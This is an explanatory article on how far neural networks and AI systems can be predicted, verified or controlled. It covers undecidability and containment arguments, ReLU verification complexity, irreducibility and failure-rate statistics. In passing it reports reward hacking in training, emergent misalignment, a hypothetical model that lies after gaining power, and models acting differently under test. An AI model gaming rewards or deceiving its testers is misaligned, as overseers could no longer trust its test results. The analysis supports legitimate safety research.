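Goldstein and colleagues found the second problem when they trained models on IFTrain, a common dataset for instruction following. Its programs check conditions such as keywords and formatting, but not whether the answer is good. Training on it often led to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checks but neglects the task, and lowered scores on a separate, harder test. The researchers' own dataset gives most of the reward for the required content. Training on it caused much less reward hacking and no decline on the separate test.

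Chang and colleagues had mixed results when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reduce its steering errors. They used two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, and changed one at a time:

| Training reward | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
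| Low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding only better calibration made side effects much worse, and rewarding only fewer side effects made calibration much worse. Rewarding a low total error greatly improved calibration and left side effects about the same. The original model's low side-effect score is partly misleading, because the model copied the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which produces no side effects.

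The trained model also handled requests to change both properties, although it had been trained only on single changes. Before training, requests that went against the usual relation between the properties, such as "harder to read but less formal", caused more side effects than requests that followed it. After training this gap almost disappeared, which the researchers describe as better separation of the two properties. But this was mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that followed the usual relation, while they hardly changed on requests that went against it.

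Narrow training can also affect behaviour on unrelated topics. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have gone on to give harmful advice about other things, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors can cause it too, even though they leave the weights unchanged.

### Do results from small models carry over?

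GenCtrl's language tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the two detailed steering studies used models with at most 12 billion, so many of the specific failures probably don't apply to current frontier models. A leading model should be able to give an odd number after any greeting, and an agent that can run code can count the letters in its own sentences.

Calibration also improves with model size in most of these experiments, although the size at which it levels off depends on the task. In the Qwen family, it levelled off early for formality but kept improving up to 14 billion parameters for the length of a short string.

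Problems with combined requests are more likely to persist, because they also appear in much stronger models. Side effects remained in GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed at least one condition in more than half of its tasks. Reasoning and repeated checking reduce such failures, and newer models do more of both.

The steering results are the hardest to extend to larger models. Outside researchers can't add steering vectors to a model without access to its weights, so most published tests use small open models. A larger model might represent each behaviour more consistently, which would make its vectors more reliable, but the experiments on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters can't show whether it does.

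## Do general arguments show that networks cannot be predicted or controlled?

Measurements on small models can't establish what larger ones will do, so some writers have looked for arguments that cover every possible network. The best-known of these, from the theory of computation and the philosophy of science, rule out certain kinds of guarantee, but none shows that a particular network is unpredictable or uncontrollable.

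### Undecidable questions about programs

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm finishes and gives the right answer in every case. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the result, so the algorithm would be wrong about that program.

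Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is never outputting a negative number. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies these results to AI. It argues that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will harm people, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful if and only if T stops, so an algorithm that could tell whether it is harmful could also tell whether T stops.

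The proof is valid, but the conclusion about containment depends on two premises. One is that a superintelligent machine can run every possible program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. The other is a strict definition of containment, under which a controller must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Neither theorem rules out a more cautious controller that blocks everything it can't prove harmless, though this controller would sometimes block harmless programs.

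The question is then how much useful work a cautious controller would allow. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that machines able to help with epidemics or poverty could not work within the limits that formal verification requires. This may be true, but it does not follow from computability theory. They also accept that people use phones safely without proof that the software is harmless, though they doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

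An undecidable problem can still have many cases that people can solve. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result allows an algorithm that answers the halting question for some programs. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the search for "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and mention about 40 five-state programs that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that any five-state program that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps, though the general problem remains undecidable.

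Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the step from Rice's theorem to conclusions about AI. Fox argues that the theorem cannot in general determine whether an algorithm can decide if an arbitrary machine is contained or moral.

### A fixed network is a finite object

A forward pass always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to answer the undecidability argument. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program could in principle run the network on each one and check the output. Any property that a program can check for a single output is therefore decidable across all possible inputs.

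Generating text adds a loop, since the model runs again after each token and might never produce the token that ends the answer. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that software already solves this by stopping after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a similar limit on the whole task.

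*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) establishes the same boundary for transformers that classify text. No algorithm can always determine whether a given idealised transformer, with unlimited input length and precision, accepts at least one input. The question becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length, or if the transformer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do.

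Decidability alone has little practical value here, because there are too many possible prompts to check. Melo and colleagues accept that checking them all is intractable and suggest filtering the output instead. A second program, the judge, examines each answer and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system never gives an answer that the judge rejects, even if nobody can predict what the model will write. The difficulty is in writing a judge that catches every harmful answer.

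### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an exhaustive search could verify one fixed, finite system, but argues that a general AI would rewrite its own code, so a certificate for one version would not cover the next. The paper proves that, for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

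That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a developer needs a proof only for the program in use. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always returns a number that is zero or higher, and the rewriting rule depends on what the current version returns for the input 0. If that number is even, the next version adds 2 to every output. If it is odd, the next version always returns −1. A program that always returns 0 then becomes one that always returns 2, then 4, and so on. It never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version is safe. The same rule makes a program that always returns 1 unsafe at the next step, so the rule satisfies the theorem's conditions.

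A developer could also accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita describes such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. This is fair, but a system may be useful without unlimited freedom to rewrite itself. The weights of most deployed language models don't change during use anyway.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from undecidability, arguing that sufficiently general AI systems must behave unpredictably and so cannot be perfectly aligned with human values. But a system that can run any program can still be predictable in some respects. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its calculator still reliably gives 4 for 2 + 2.

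Their experiments can't support the mathematical claim either. They had language models debate ten ethical topics, with some participants introducing provocative arguments, and found that open models changed their opinions more than proprietary ones. This measures how easily particular models are influenced, not whether control is possible in principle.

### The cost of checking every input

Even when all the weights of a small network are known, it can be hard to find out what it does across all its inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and return the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that deciding whether any input in a given range produces an output in another given range is NP-complete.

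The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU neuron can test this condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The inner sum is then 0, so y is 0. In every other case the sum is at least 1, so y is 1. A final neuron adds up the results for all n conditions, so the network can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

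"NP" means that a proposed solution is easy to check, in this case by running the network on it once. The original proof left a gap, because a solution might need numbers with too many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) closed the gap by proving a limit on the number of digits needed. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single layer.

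Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether a fast method exists for NP-complete problems, which is the P versus NP question. NP-completeness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast method handles every network. It also doesn't determine how slow the best method must be.

For some transformers, the result does not depend on the answer to P versus NP. Sälzer and colleagues showed that when transformers use fixed-width numbers and have no limit on input length, the problem they studied is at least as hard as every problem in a larger class called NEXPTIME. Other theorems prove that no fast method can solve every case of a problem this hard.

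### What verifiers can prove

Worst-case results apply to the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Verification programs take advantage of this by checking whole ranges of inputs at once.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x). A verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Each part is at most 0.5, so adding the two limits shows only that the output is at most 1. The verifier then splits the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases. When x is at least 0.5, the second part is zero, so the output is at most 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the first part is zero, so the output is again at most 0.5.

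Splitting on every neuron in this way could produce 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. This took only about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, because most of the possible cases did not need checking.

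For another property, the verifier found an input on which a network gave different advice from the table it was meant to replace. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out faults between the tested points.

Verifiers have since become more capable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 competing tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the benchmarks include image classifiers as well as the aircraft networks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one, which discouraged guessing. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

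Rounding also limits these proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, so an input very close to a boundary can break a rule on one implementation and satisfy it on another. The competition ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which made the scoring repeatable but didn't show whether such an input would break the rule on other software.

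For language models, defining the property is often harder than doing the calculation. Engineers can express "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this advice is harmful".

### When the only way to know is to run it

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose result can only be learned by carrying out every step. His examples are often rows of black and white cells that all update at the same time according to a simple rule.

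Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, a short calculation proves, without running the steps, that only the two outermost cells are black after 1,024 steps. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern looks random near the centre, and Wolfram proposed it as an example of irreducibility.

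Applied to AI, the argument is that a large network is irreducible, so nobody can know what it will do without running it. This claim needs evidence for each network, because size alone doesn't make a network irreducible. For example, a network with a trillion weights, all zero, is trivial to predict. Even if a network is irreducible, an engineer can run a copy of it to see its answer in advance. This is harder for an agent that deals with people and markets, because the engineer can't copy them, and chaos can make long forecasts harder still.

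Irreducible processes can also have predictable features. A Rule 30 pattern spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell 1,001 places from the starting cell must still be white after 1,000 steps. Similarly, if the software running a language model removes a token from the list of candidates before every choice, that token will never appear in an answer. An agent with a prepaid card can't spend more than the card's balance, however unpredictable its purchases are. With limits like these, people can control some of a system's behavior without predicting its individual outputs.

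### Can testing show what a model has learned?

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that safety tests can never reliably show which goals a language model has learned. Arvan, a philosopher, summarised the argument for Scientific American after publishing it in an academic journal. It has three main premises:

1. A model can face an unlimited number of situations.
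2. Researchers can test only a small share of them, and can't safely test some of the most important ones, such as a model having power over humanity.
3. For any set of test results, infinitely many goals fit all the results but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Arvan's example compares two rules. The first is to "tell humans the truth". The second is to "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity" at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Both rules fit every observation before that date. The date has passed, but the example works just as well with a later one.

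The first premise is slightly wrong, since a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, though too many for this to help a tester much. The third premise is true, but it applies to all knowledge drawn from experience. For example, a bridge's test results are all consistent with it collapsing next Tuesday, and a friend's lifetime of honesty is consistent with a plan to lie tomorrow. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) describes how it affects machine learning too, because past observations may not predict new data.

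If the argument showed that testing tells us nothing about a model's future behaviour, it would show that past experience tells us nothing about how bridges or friends will behave. It would also undermine Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, through policing, deterrence and social incentives, because the only reason to expect deterrence to work is that it has worked before.

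In practice, people prefer some explanations to others that fit the same results. An engineer rejects the hypothesis "collapses next Tuesday" because nothing known about steel would make the date matter. For a neural network, a researcher can ask whether training would have rewarded a hidden condition and look for signs of it in the network's internal state. Such evidence is imperfect, but it supplements the test results. For small networks, a verifier can also prove a property for every input in a range, including untested ones.

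Arvan has a stronger point about deception. Unlike a bridge, a language model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. If so, good results on even a large number of tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This concern depends on facts about particular models, which researchers can investigate, whereas the argument from infinitely many goals would apply equally to a model that never deceived anyone.

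### Predicting averages

Someone who can't predict a model's next answer may still be able to predict its error rate. Similarly, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January.

A model's error rate can be predictable even if nobody knows which answers will be wrong. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the error rate over n answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). With p = 2 percent and 10,000 answers, the expected number of errors is 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the total will usually be between 172 and 228.

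Developers make a similar kind of forecast when they decide how large a model to train. They measure the loss of several small models and fit a curve such as:

L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and the other three numbers come from the measurements. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11 percent. The curve predicts average loss, which may not show whether the model will acquire a particular skill.

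Rare events are much harder to predict from tests. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. A thousand tests would almost certainly find nothing, but a service with ten million requests a day would have about ten failures in that time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence would take around three million clean tests.

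Averages also change when the requests change. If a model gets 1 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones wrong, its error rate is 2.9 percent when a tenth of the questions are hard and 10.5 percent when half are. A tester who knows both rates can calculate the average for any mix of the two, but not if users start asking a kind of question that the tests didn't include. A faulty software update can also cause thousands of similar errors at once, so failures after one shouldn't be assumed to be independent.

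An attacker changes the conditions deliberately. Someone who finds a rare prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions can reuse it, and the model's failure rate for that person may be close to 100 percent, however low the average is.
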